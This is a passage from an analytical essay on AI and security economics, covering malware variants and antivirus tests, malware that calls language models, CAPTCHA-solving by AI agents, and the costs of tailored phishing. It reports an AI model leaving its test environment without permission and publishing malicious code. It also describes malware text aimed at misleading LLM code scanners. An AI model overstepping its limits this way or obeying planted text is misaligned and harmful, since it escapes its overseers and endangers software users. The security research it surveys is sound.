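The proof only rules out a detector that never makes a mistake, so antivirus software can still be useful. A detector that classes Cohen's self-contradicting program as a virus is wrong, but blocking that program does no harm because nobody needs it. Cohen suggested accepting some false positives and some missed viruses to catch many others. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, similarly argues that defenders should redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

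Cohen also noted that a defender can write a detector for any particular virus, and an attacker can write a virus that gets past any particular detector. Cohen therefore suggested that a "balance of coexistent viruses and defenses" could exist, although it was unclear how it would end once both sides could evolve. The theorem therefore favours neither side in practice. The outcome depends on how much effort each new version takes the attacker and how many versions the defender can catch with one response.

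### What a changed file gets past

According to the *Real-World Protection Test (July-October 2022)* from AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing institute, an antivirus product can stop an attack when the user opens a web address, when a malicious file downloads, when the computer saves or opens the file, or when the file runs. Changing the file affects some of these checks much more than others.

The simplest check computes a fingerprint of the whole file and looks for it on a list of known malware. Changing a single byte changes the fingerprint, so automatic variation defeats this check. A signature taken from part of the code still matches after small changes elsewhere in the file, but not after a thorough rewrite. Signatures remain useful for cleaning up, because an updated list can find malware that reached a company's file server before anyone recognised it.

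More general rules match features that many malicious programs share, such as an unusual combination of functions or a large block of encrypted data. Antivirus makers now derive many of these rules by machine learning. One rule can cover thousands of versions, and a new version evades it only if it changes the features the rule relies on. Attackers can test files against their own copy of a product, much as Cohen's imaginary program calls the detector. But a file that passes may not pass for long, because the maker can change its rules an hour later.

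The next check runs the file in a simulated computer, a method antivirus companies adopted against polymorphic viruses. Rearranging or re-encrypting the code makes little difference to this check. Malware can still escape detection if it recognises the simulation or waits until the check is over. Selcuk and colleagues' review implies that no simulation can find every trigger.

If the file runs on the real computer, the product can watch its behaviour. A program that rapidly encrypts hundreds of documents looks like ransomware, however its code is written. Varying the code doesn't evade this check unless it also changes what the program does, and ransomware can't avoid encrypting files. The disadvantage is that the malware has already started, so AV-Comparatives waits several minutes in its tests for the product to stop the malware and undo the damage.

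Reputation checks turn variation against the attacker by treating rare files as suspicious. The antivirus product looks up on its maker's servers how many other computers have the same file and when it was first seen. A file made for one victim has never appeared anywhere else. But legitimate software can be rare too. Suppose a company's staff download 10,000 programs a year, of which 100 are rare, and 10 of those are malicious. Blocking all the rare programs would stop the 10 malicious ones but also block 90 legitimate ones. Small software makers would suffer most, since almost nobody has their new releases at first.

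AV-Comparatives found a similar trade-off for websites. Products that block sites based on reputation can score higher on protection because they block many new or unpopular sites, but they may raise more false alarms. In AV-Comparatives' 2022 consumer test, Trend Micro missed one of 626 attacks but blocked 42 legitimate sites and files, while ESET missed seven and blocked one legitimate item.

Software makers can also sign their programs with a secret key. Any later change to the file invalidates the signature, so an attacker who wants every version to have a valid signature has to sign each one. The authority that vouches for the key can withdraw its approval once someone discovers the abuse.

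An allow list goes further and blocks every program that an administrator has not approved, so producing more variants doesn't help an attacker. Cohen's theorem is not an obstacle because an allow list doesn't have to determine which programs are malicious. However, allow lists are inconvenient for people who often install new software, and they don't stop an intruder who misuses an approved program.

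### Half a million new files a day

Mutation engines were already producing endless versions of viruses in the early 1990s. Criminals also came to rely on packers, which compress or encrypt a finished program and add a short routine that restores it in memory. Legitimate developers use packers to shrink downloads or deter copying, so defenders can't simply block every packed file.

Criminals later moved the mutation engine from the virus to their own servers, which could issue a new file to each visitor. When the engine runs on a server, researchers see only the files that come out, and can't take the engine apart to work out what it can produce, as they could when the virus carried it.

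The number of new files shows how common this became. AV-TEST, a German testing institute, gives these figures, some of which it published per second and which are converted here to days:

| Year | New malicious programs a day |
|---|---|
| 2016 | about 430,000 |
| 2017 | about 340,000 |
| 2018 | 376,639 |
| 2022 | over 450,000 |
| 2026 | over 450,000 |

The first figure comes from AV-TEST's *Current Risk Scenario* (2016) and the next two from its *Heightened Threat Scenario* (2019). The last two, which also include potentially unwanted programs, come from the institute's statistics page, *Malware*. The April 2022 version of that page had the same sentence, so AV-TEST may not have updated the figure since. The security company Kaspersky counted an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, up 7% from 2024, according to The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day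 in 2025*. This also suggests slow growth.

Hardly any of these can be programs written from scratch. If each took one programmer one day, criminals would need 450,000 programmers working every day. Most of the files are much more likely to be variants from a far smaller number of families, which are groups of malware that share most of their code. Each variant counts as new because its fingerprint is new. AV-TEST also notes that many samples are active only for a short time, as you would expect if criminals generate them with software and soon discard them.

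Attackers had practically unlimited variants years before they had language models. If variation alone could defeat malware detection, it should have done so by 2016. Language models could still make a difference, because a packer mostly changes how a program is packaged, not what it does. A model could write a program that reaches the same goal through different steps, which might get past rules and behaviour checks that a packer can't.

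### Malware that calls a language model

The clearest attempts at this are programs that contact a model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described the first ones the group identified, and the group's later reports added others. The table separates experiments from programs that attackers used.

| Malware | What the model did | Status when reported |
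|---|---|---|
| PromptFlux | Rewrote the malware's own code | Experiment |
| PromptLock | Wrote ransomware scripts during the attack | Experiment |
| HonestCue | Wrote code to fetch and run more malware | No known attacks |
| PromptSteal | Wrote commands to collect documents | Used against Ukraine |
| QuietVault | Searched infected computers for secrets | Used in attacks |
| CanFail, LongStream | Wrote filler code in advance | Used against Ukrainian organisations |

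PromptFlux comes closest to the endlessly changing malware that people fear. One version asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite its entire source code every hour to avoid detection. But Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that PromptFlux was still in development and could not break into a network or device. In some samples, its developer had disabled the function that replaced the old code. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind the malware.

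Like the early encrypted viruses, PromptFlux has a part that must survive every change. Each new version has to include a key to access Gemini and the instructions for the next rewrite. Gemini may be able to disguise these, but the malware still has to contact Google, which can cancel the key.

Hourly rewriting also costs much more than packing, which is almost free. On 100,000 infected computers, it would take 2.4 million requests a day, or $2,400 at an assumed tenth of a cent per request. An attacker could avoid both problems by running a model on a private server and sending out finished variants, but that is close to what criminals already do with packers.

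PromptSteal matters more because Russian military hackers used it against Ukrainian targets, as Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports. The malware posed as an image generator and queried an openly available model for commands that would gather documents and details of the computer. The commands were not in the file, so a scanner could not find them there. But the malware still had to copy the documents and send them to an outside server, which behaviour checks can look for.

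The other cases that reached victims are more conventional. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026) described how attackers had padded CanFail and LongStream with harmless code, apparently written by a model, to hide what the programs did. LongStream checks 32 times whether the computer is on daylight saving time. In CanFail, the model left comments identifying the unused blocks of code. In 1984, Cohen described a virus that inserted random statements between the necessary ones, so the main novelty is that the filler now resembles something a person might write.

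Attackers have also begun to target defenders' models. FruitShell, which lets an intruder control a computer remotely, contains text meant to mislead security systems that use a language model to inspect code. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed it in real attacks. A product that relied only on such a model would have a new weakness, but checks that ignore the text would still work.

These cases show that attackers are trying the idea, but not that it works better than a packer. A direct test would make variants of the same malware with a packer and with a model, then compare how many of each get past several commercial products. Good public figures from such tests are scarce. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen government-backed hackers gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Its researchers thought HonestCue was the work of one person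 or a small group running tests, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing a shift towards autonomous teams of AI agents, which changes who carries out an attack more than how a file avoids detection.

### Detection rates in 2022 and 2026

If model-written variants were defeating antivirus products on a large scale, the products should be missing more malware than they did before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. AV-Comparatives has tested business products in much the same way before and after that date. One test exposes each product to live attacks from the web. The other tests whether it can stop about a thousand recent malicious files, first by scanning them and then by monitoring those the scan missed.

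Twelve products, including those from Microsoft, Bitdefender, Kaspersky and CrowdStrike, were in both AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test August-September 2022* (2022) and its *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026). The count excludes Trellix, which seems to have entered a different product each year. The table gives simple averages for the twelve.

| Average per product | 2022 | 2026 |
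|---|---|---|
| Web attacks missed | 0.74% | 0.96% |
| Malicious files missed | 0.37% | 1.06% |
| False alarms in the web test | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The change in the web test is tiny, less than half an extra miss per product across the 200 attacks in the 2026 test. A change in method may explain part of it. AV-Comparatives' *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test February-March 2026* (2026) explains that, since the start of 2026, testers have discarded some attacks that every product detected from the consumer test, to keep the set at 100 a month. The business test also had exactly 100 a month, so it may follow the same rule. If the testers discarded 20 such attacks, the comparable figure for 2026 would be 0.87%.

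In the file test, the average miss rate almost tripled from 2022, with most of the increase coming from two products. K7's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 4.0%, and Sophos's from 0.2% to 3.4%. The average for the other ten rose from 0.40% to 0.53%. Still, nine of the twelve products missed a larger share of files than in 2022.

Some products may have got worse at catching malware because malware became more evasive, or because their makers tried harder to avoid false alarms. AV-Comparatives also tests each product for false alarms on uncommon files and software that businesses rarely use. Six of the nine products that got worse raised fewer false alarms on this test in 2026 than in 2022. Cisco, for example, went from more than 125 to between 16 and 30. It may have accepted missing slightly more malware in order to block much less legitimate software. That trade-off can't explain K7's decline,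 because its false alarms stayed in the average range. Elastic missed 1% of the malware files in 2022 and none in 2026, so whatever changed in the malware did not defeat every product.

The tests show no sign that detection has collapsed. It may have declined modestly, but two rounds of testing are too few to tell a trend from one bad month.

They are also weak evidence about rare malware. The testers look for malicious websites that threaten ordinary users, so they are unlikely to find a file that an attacker made for one company. AV-Comparatives warns that a perfect score means only that a product blocked all the widespread samples in the test. Even for widespread malware, a product that stops 200 attacks out of 200 could have a true miss rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

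These figures may also overstate the protection many businesses get. The makers chose the settings for the business tests, and AV-Comparatives notes that some products come with all their protection switched off until an administrator configures them. So a firm without a capable administrator can buy one of the best products and still be poorly protected.

### Intruders who log in

A more fundamental objection is that antivirus tests measure how well products detect malicious files, and an intrusion may not involve any. An intruder with a stolen password can log in like an employee and use the software already installed. A product could therefore score 100% in every test and still not prevent the damage.

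AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), a press release from AV-Comparatives, describes a breach at the medical technology company Stryker in which attackers factory-reset more than 200,000 devices. They didn't need a sophisticated exploit. A factory reset is an ordinary function, and neither a file scanner nor an allow list would normally block it.

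One of the most advanced uses of AI by criminals so far is an exploit for bypassing a second login check, which Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026. The exploit still required a valid username and password.

The objection is right about what the tests can measure, but malware detection still matters because attackers often need malware to steal the passwords in the first place. The Daily Star reports Kaspersky figures showing a 59% rise in password-stealing malware in 2025. QuietVault, one of the programs that call a model, steals login tokens from software developers and then uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for more secrets. A product that catches either kind of program prevents some later intrusions that would have involved no malware.

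Even a low miss rate can endanger an organisation, because one stolen password may be enough to breach it. Suppose every employee encounters one password-stealing program a year, and the antivirus product misses 1% of them at random. A company with ten employees then has about a 10% chance of at least one infection that year, while a company with 1,000 employees should expect ten infections. A 99% catch rate protects an individual fairly well, but a large company also needs defences that make a stolen password less useful, such as a second login check.

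Some testers try to cover more of the attack. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) records that SE Labs, a competitor of AV-Comparatives, included targeted attacks using well-established techniques in its tests for that quarter. Such tests can show whether a product detects an intruder after the first step, though they still depend on which techniques the testers choose.

Cohen recognised in 1984 that malicious programs use the same computer services as legitimate ones, so a defender who watches behaviour has to decide which uses are legitimate. The scale of a request can help with that decision, since companies routinely reset single lost laptops but almost never have a routine reason to reset 200,000 devices at once. A company can limit how many devices one account may reset, or require a second person to approve large requests, and neither rule depends on recognising a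 malicious file.

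## What happened to CAPTCHAs once machines could solve them

Good mail filters and antivirus products still stop nearly all the attacks in public tests. CAPTCHAs have fared worse, because free software on an ordinary laptop can now pass the most widely used ones. Yet websites still offer free accounts and most remain usable, so other defences must now block much of the abuse that CAPTCHAs used to block.

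### A test built on an unsolved problem

In 1999 the website Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT then wrote one for MIT. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, used this episode to show why websites needed CAPTCHAs.

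They could not prove that no program would ever pass such a test, since the human brain passes it and they regarded the brain as a kind of program. So they borrowed an approach from cryptography, which rests on problems that experts have tried and failed to solve. The designer of a CAPTCHA picks a problem that AI researchers agree is hard, such as reading distorted words. The test then has to meet two conditions:

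- At least a share *α* of people pass it with a probability above *β*.
- Anyone who has a program that passes with a probability above *η* can use it to solve the hard AI problem.

An attacker may know everything about how a CAPTCHA works except the random choices behind each puzzle. "CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" describes a win-win situation in which either the test keeps programs out or whoever breaks it has solved a useful problem in AI. Many AI researchers expected all such problems to be solved eventually. A website could then switch to another problem, because a sign-up test only has to keep programs out for a few minutes, unlike an encrypted file, which may have to stay secret for years.

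A CAPTCHA can work even if people are only slightly better at it than programs, because the website can repeat the test. If people pass 90% of the time and programs 10%, requiring two passes in a row lets in 81% of people and 1% of programs. With more rounds and some allowance for mistakes, the website can let in almost all people and keep out almost all programs. This only works while people are better at the test than programs.

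### A tenth of a cent per attempt

Spammers could pay people to solve the puzzles without waiting for AI to improve. Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions from eight services in 2009 and 2010, but did not use them on the websites the puzzles came from. The services charged between $1 and $20 per thousand solutions. All but one got 86 to 89% of the puzzles right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

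To find out where the workers were, the researchers sent the services puzzles that asked for numbers written in 21 languages, and others that asked for the current time. Workers at most of the services did well in Chinese, and some did well in Russian or Indian languages. Of the answers that gave a recognisable time, 78% matched China's time zone. The owner of one service said its workers were in China, India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. Workers typically earned between 50 cents and a dollar per thousand puzzles. At about 12 seconds per puzzle, that is 15 to 30 cents an hour.

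Software could not compete with human workers on price. Motoyama and colleagues calculated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would have to attempt over 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per thousand solved. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before a program reached that number.

At $1 per thousand, a CAPTCHA works like a tax of a tenth of a cent on each attempt. Whether an attacker pays it depends on what the attempt earns:

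| Use of one solved CAPTCHA | Earnings | Left after the CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Account that sends 50 spam messages | 0.05 cents | −0.05 cents |
| Account that sends 1,000 spam messages | 1 cent | 0.9 cents |
| Account sold at $8 per thousand | 0.8 cents | 0.7 cents |
| One guess at a stolen password | 0.05 cents | −0.05 cents |
| One concert ticket for resale | $20 | just under $20 |

The spam figures use Motoyama and colleagues' rough estimate that each message earns a thousandth of a cent, so an account breaks even after about 100 messages. Fake Gmail accounts had typically sold for $8 per thousand. The ticket profit and the password figure are both assumptions. The password figure supposes that one guess in 10,000 opens an account worth $5. All of MIT's votes in the Slashdot poll would have cost about $21.

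Krebs on Security (2012) argued that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective at preventing automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. That is true if the aim is to prevent these sign-ups altogether, but Motoyama and colleagues thought CAPTCHAs were still useful because they cheaply remove the least profitable abuse. The website can then save more expensive defences, such as text-message checks, for accounts that are about to become profitable. If an email provider closes spam accounts before their hundredth message, the attacker loses money even when the CAPTCHA is solved.

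### When software overtook people

Once software could read distorted text, many websites relied on picture puzzles, which ask the visitor to pick the squares that show an object such as a bus. By 2016, programs could solve about 71% of Google's picture puzzles.

By 2023, programs were better at the tests than people. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles et al., 2023) compared bots with 1,400 people who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs in total. The bots were right 85 to 100% of the time, mostly above 96%, while people were right 50 to 85% of the time. The human figures for distorted text are rough, because they measure how often people agreed on an answer. Bots were also faster on every type except Google's picture puzzle, which took both about 18 seconds. In a more natural setting, people took 22 seconds to solve that puzzle.

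Repeating a CAPTCHA now favors programs over people, the opposite of what its inventors intended. If programs pass 96% of the time and people 70%, requiring two passes in a row lets in 92% of programs and only 49% of people.

CAPTCHAs also burden legitimate visitors more than attackers. If a visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, spending 22 seconds on a puzzle costs them about nine cents, or ninety times what an attacker paid a worker to solve one in 2010.

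In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) solved 100% of Google's picture puzzles with a bot that faced about as many puzzles per visit as people did. They also found evidence that Google relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who was human, so the puzzle itself seems to have contributed little to the decision by then.

### Browsing agents in 2025 and 2026

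A program that recognises buses is useless if the website asks for something else, but an AI agent that operates a browser could in principle handle any puzzle a person can. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of interactive CAPTCHA, including counting and slider puzzles, and found that the agents performed far below human level.

A year later, the best agents could solve most common types. Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of puzzles across ten types, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%. For eight of the types, the researchers also checked whether the clicks and drags looked like a plausible way of reaching the answer:

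| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and plausible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.8% | 26.3% |

So a website could still have stopped most of these agents by watching how they solved the puzzle. But nobody had trained them to pass that check, and training can make a large difference. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) took a small, openly available model that solved 11% of their puzzles and trained it on 12,000 examples. It then solved 70% at the first attempt and 86% within five, compared with 94% for people. The untrained model had often failed simply because it never pressed the submit button.

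Defenders can still invent harder puzzles, as von Ahn and colleagues suggested. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents 27 new families of puzzles that people solved almost every time and leading agents solved less than 10% of the time. In *CaptchaAgent*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that agents still had difficulty with exact counting, geometry and steps in a fixed order. A program can generate endless puzzles within each family, but people have to design each new family, and attackers can train on it as soon as it appears.

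*CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) simulates a year-long arms race between a CAPTCHA defender and an automated solver. The defender altered its images every month to fool the solver's fast image detector. Each time, the solver recovered, because a slower model still recognised the altered images well enough to retrain the detector. Real defenders could also change the task, so the simulation probably makes the attacker's job look too easy.

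Some very capable models still struggle with CAPTCHAs. During a test of its hacking abilities, Anthropic's Mythos 5 got onto the internet without permission and tried to publish malicious code in a public software library. Writing the code was easy, but the library required an account, and the sign-up page had a CAPTCHA. Hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript deal with this obstacle, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA* (Сизов, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account of the model going over the same images so many times that the puzzle expired. The model eventually published the code, so the CAPTCHA only delayed the attack.

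A criminal doesn't need a general-purpose agent that is good at puzzles, because cheaper specialised tools exist. In *Robot Visions*, Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) used free image-recognition models on a laptop to pass 92.6% of 500 live sessions with Google's picture puzzles. They allowed up to 20 puzzles per session, and the median successful session took 57 seconds. A paid AI assistant was more accurate on individual puzzles, but it was often too slow for the time limit and cost 15 to 27 cents per puzzle, at least 150 times the lowest price of a human solution in 2010.

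The free method saves attackers little money. Including failures, it took about 104 seconds per pass, so a laptop handling one session at a time would pass about 830 a day. At the lowest 2010 price, people would have done the same work for 83 cents. Cheap labour had already pushed the price that low before software could compete.

### What websites check instead

Many websites now use a risk score, as Google's reCAPTCHA does. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other websites, combines known signs of automated browsers with checks inside the browser and machine learning. Google's score also depends on cookies, browsing history and the reputation of the visitor's Google account. An attacker therefore has to maintain browsers or accounts that look established. Most visitors lose no time, but they give up some privacy, and anyone who signs out and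 deletes cookies looks more like a bot.

A low score often leads to a picture puzzle, which Sivakorn and Gottlieb call the weakest link in the defence. A bot that fails the difficult check gets a second chance at an easy one. The website could block all suspicious visits instead, but if it had 100,000 human visitors a day and wrongly suspected 2% of them, it would turn away 2,000 people daily.

With device attestation, a website requires proof that a visit comes from a genuine phone or computer. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the device's hardware, and the device uses it to sign a statement that the website can check. The attacker then needs real devices. If a used phone costs $50 and a website allows ten accounts per phone, each account costs $5, or 5,000 times as much as a CAPTCHA at $1 per thousand. But to enforce that limit, somebody has to recognise the phone when it returns,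 which is a risk to privacy. If the limit is instead ten accounts a day, the same phone can open 3,650 in a year, at 1.4 cents each. Attestation takes up none of ordinary users' time, but it can exclude people with old devices or operating systems that the manufacturer doesn't approve. It also doesn't show whether a person or an AI agent is using the phone.

There is some evidence that phone checks work. Google began requiring a text-message code for suspicious sign-ups, such as several from the same internet address. According to Motoyama and colleagues, fake Gmail accounts then became hard to buy at any price, although they called this evidence anecdotal. If a usable number costs ten cents, a spammer has to send 10,000 messages from the account to recover that cost. Phone checks also require users to own a phone and trust the website with their number.

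Some websites go further and ask for an identity document. An attacker then needs a stolen or forged one, which should cost far more than a phone number. However, people without identity documents can't get in, and the website may end up with a collection worth stealing.

Proof of work makes the visitor's computer perform a calculation that is hard to do but easy to check. It requires no personal information, but it costs attackers very little. If an attacker can rent a processor for four cents an hour, a calculation has to run for 90 seconds to cost a tenth of a cent. Few visitors would wait that long, and the owner of a botnet uses other people's processors for free. Proof of work is better suited to protecting a server from overload, since the server can wait to commit resources until the visitor's computer has finished the calculation.

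Websites also want to admit some programs, such as search engines and agents that shop for their users. The operator of a permitted bot can sign each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against the matching public key. Signing doesn't stop criminals from sending unsigned requests, but it lets a website refuse unsigned bots without losing the useful ones. People who write their own small programs, or use an agent that the website doesn't recognise, may be locked out. *CAPTA* (2026) turns the CAPTCHA into a way to identify which language model an agent runs on.

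### Did the balance break or move?

The standard picture puzzle has failed as a test that separates people from programs. This matters most for websites that have no other defence. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a finding that over a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, and that 94% of those use visual puzzles. That is about 235,000 websites, though many of them probably have other checks. A small forum that relied on the puzzle no longer imposes even the tenth-of-a-cent cost that used to make the least profitable spam not worth posting.

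Sivakorn and Gottlieb also cite a figure from Imperva, which sells protection against bots, that bots account for over half of all internet traffic. This is weak evidence that the balance broke, because search engine crawlers are bots too, and the figure doesn't measure how many bots got past a defence or did damage once they had.

For large services, the balance seems to have shifted to other defenses. By about 2010, they no longer relied on CAPTCHAs alone. Yahoo was closing half of its new accounts within a week in 2011, and Google's phone checks seem to have made fake accounts scarce while CAPTCHA solutions were getting cheaper. If a phone number costs an attacker ten cents, making CAPTCHA solving free reduces the cost of an account by only about 1%.

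Most of this evidence is old, however, and AI agents may become better at imitating human browsing. A lasting fall in the price of accounts that have passed a phone check would be the clearest sign that the equilibrium had broken, while cheaper CAPTCHA solutions would no longer be strong evidence of it.

The move has burdened ordinary users. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of over 3,600 people who used Google's checkbox and picture puzzles, concluded that websites should stop using them. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found that non-native English speakers were generally slower, and that the audio versions, which blind people depend on, were particularly difficult. eBay served 14 million CAPTCHAs in one week, and if nearly 1% were audio, that is almost 140,000. A risk score or a phone check would spare blind people the audio test but cause trouble for people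 who block tracking or have no phone.

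## Does tailored fraud now pay against ordinary people?

Language models have made it cheap to research one person and write a message for them. Whether ordinary people are now profitable to target depends on how much money they eventually send and what else a criminal has to spend on them.

### Why criminals left most people alone

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, compared the costs of sending everyone the same attack and working on people one at a time. His example is a spam campaign about the size of Storm's pharmacy campaign, with 350 million emails and $2,800 in revenue, which he assumed just covered its costs. At the American minimum wage, the same $2,800 would pay for an attacker to spend an hour on each of 386 people. To break even, the targeted attacker has to earn $7.25 per person, about 900,000 times the less than a thousandth of a cent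 that the spammer needs per email.

A better response rate can't close a gap that wide. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72%, or 4.5 times as many, fell for a tailored one. The targeted attacker must therefore be able to identify victims with far more money than average. By Herley's figures, only 1.8% of Americans had above-average wealth, so nearly everyone else was safe from attacks that took an hour each.

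Herley also calculated that, for a campaign like this one, a spammer should personalise emails automatically only if the extra cost stayed below $0.00002 per email. Researchers have since used language models to tailor emails for three or four cents each, well over a thousand times too much for selling pills. But at five cents a person, $2,800 pays for 56,000 targets instead of 386, and each has to bring in only five cents on average to break even. That could be worthwhile for a fraud that takes hundreds or thousands of dollars from each victim.

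### The cost of answering a reply

Many frauds start with a mass email that costs almost nothing to send, and become expensive only when people reply. The scammer then has to write back, often many times, and most of the people who replied will lose interest or see through the story. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats these people as the scammer's false positives, because they take up effort and pay nothing. In simplified form, pursuing a reply is worthwhile when:

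**chance of payment × gain > cost of the conversation**

Suppose a fraudster makes $2,000 from each victim who pays. If each conversation costs $20 in labor, at least one in 100 has to lead to a payment for the fraudster to break even. If software can hold the conversation for $0.20, one in 10,000 is enough.

This explains why scammers say they are from Nigeria, the puzzle in the paper's title. On a website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country, although many people associate such stories with fraud. A more believable story would attract more people who would pay, but also far more who would give up halfway. The implausible story puts off sceptics before the scammer spends time on them. Herley inferred this from the model and did not compare what different emails earned.

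The same model shows the effect of cheaper conversations. In this example, a million people reply, 1% of them would eventually pay, and each payment is worth $180. When the scammer ranks people by how likely they seem to pay, a random payer ranks above a random non-payer 90% of the time. The first row uses Herley's results, and the other two apply the same formula to lower costs.

| Cost of one conversation | Victims who pay | Others pursued | Scammer's profit |
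|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 3,400 | 13,000 | $350,000 |
| $2 | 8,000 | 167,000 | $1.1 million |
| $0.20 | 9,800 | 616,000 | $1.6 million |

At a cost of $20, the scammer does best by ignoring about two-thirds of the people who would pay, because finding them would mean talking to too many who wouldn't. A hundredfold fall in cost nearly triples the number of victims, but the scammer also bothers 47 times as many people who never pay.

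Cheaper conversations also make a scammer less likely to run out of money before finding a victim. In another of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. A scammer with $10,000 can make 500 attempts and has a 60% chance of finding no victims. At $0.20 per attempt, the same budget covers 50,000 attempts, enough to find about 50 victims.

If automation has cut the cost of each conversation, we should expect scammers to tell more plausible stories and to pursue more people and smaller sums. When one reply in 100 leads to a payment, cutting the cost of a conversation from $20 to $0.20 lowers the break-even payment from $2,000 to $20.

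### A trial with 101 people

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (February 2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested the first step of such a fraud, getting someone to click. They recruited 101 people through flyers and email lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The participants stated their university and field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers told them about the phishing and the recording of clicks only afterwards. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25.

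| Email | Share who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, toned down to get past filters | 12% |
| One email by human experts, sent to the whole group | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI for each person | 54% |
| The same, with corrections by a person | 56% |

For the two AI groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each person, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. In 8%, the model found the right person but little information, and in 4% it described the wrong person. Knowing each person's university and field made the search easier, so a criminal who starts with only a name would probably get worse profiles.

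The researchers did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person. The automated version cost about four cents per email. Having a person check and correct the AI's work took less than three minutes on average but hardly changed the click rate.

With groups this small, the true click rate for the AI emails could be anywhere from about 36% to 71%. The comparison with human experts is even less certain. A formatting mistake turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). The difference could be due to chance, and the experts' overall click rate of 54% is based on only 13 clicks.

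The evidence was published in 2026, but the testing and both models date from 2024. Later models should be at least as good at finding people and writing to them, though we can't tell from the trial how many more people would click as a result.

The 54% and 12% click rates compare tailored email with ordinary spam. They don't show that AI makes phishing four and a half times as effective, because the human-written email also reached 54%. The experiment Herley cited in 2010 found the same ratio, years before language models could write such emails. Tailoring raises the response, and language models reduce the cost of tailoring. The 54% for AI phishing is a click rate from about 25 university volunteers, not a general success rate.

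### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues estimated profit by multiplying the click rate by the share of clicks that lead to money and by the amount taken, then subtracting costs. They measured only the click rate. They set the amount taken at $136, an average based on figures from security vendors. They estimated the share of clicks that lead to money using conversion rates from legitimate marketing, which were 0.6% in the worst industry, 2.35% in the median case and 7.9% in the best.

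Each email cost about nine cents: four for the models, one for the web domain that sends it, and the rest for a minute of somebody's time at a world average wage of $2.25 an hour. The researchers concluded that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. They estimated that the tool cost $16,120 to build, which a criminal would recover after targeting about 2,800 people at the highest conversion rate, 9,900 at the median and 46,000 at the lowest.

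A trial with older people produced a much lower click rate. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people clicked, which is 11% of the volunteers but only 4.5% of the emails. The paper calls these 12 people "compromised", although all they did was open a link. The trial had no comparison group, and the models did not research each person, so it does not show that older people are harder to fool. It does provide a more cautious click rate to put into the same calculation:

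| Share of clicks that lead to money | Profit per email if 54% click | Profit per email if 4.5% click |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.35 | −$0.05 |
| 2.35% | $1.63 | $0.06 |
| 7.9% | $5.69 | $0.39 |

At the lower click rate and the median conversion rate, the criminal would have to target about 290,000 people, rather than 9,900, to recover the cost of the tool. A criminal with a large list of names could still do that, but the margin is thin.

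The calculation also leaves out the work of turning a click into money, which is the cost in Herley's condition, so Heiding and colleagues say that it probably overestimates profits. If every click led to a conversation that cost the attacker $20, the median profit of $1.63 per email would become a loss of about $9, but at $0.20 per conversation the profit would still be about $1.52. So the estimate holds up only if software can both write the emails and carry on the conversations.

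Few trials follow targets after they click, partly because doing so could harm people. For ethical reasons, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) did not even measure whether its targets clicked, and instead asked readers to rate how suspicious the emails looked.

### A week of conversation

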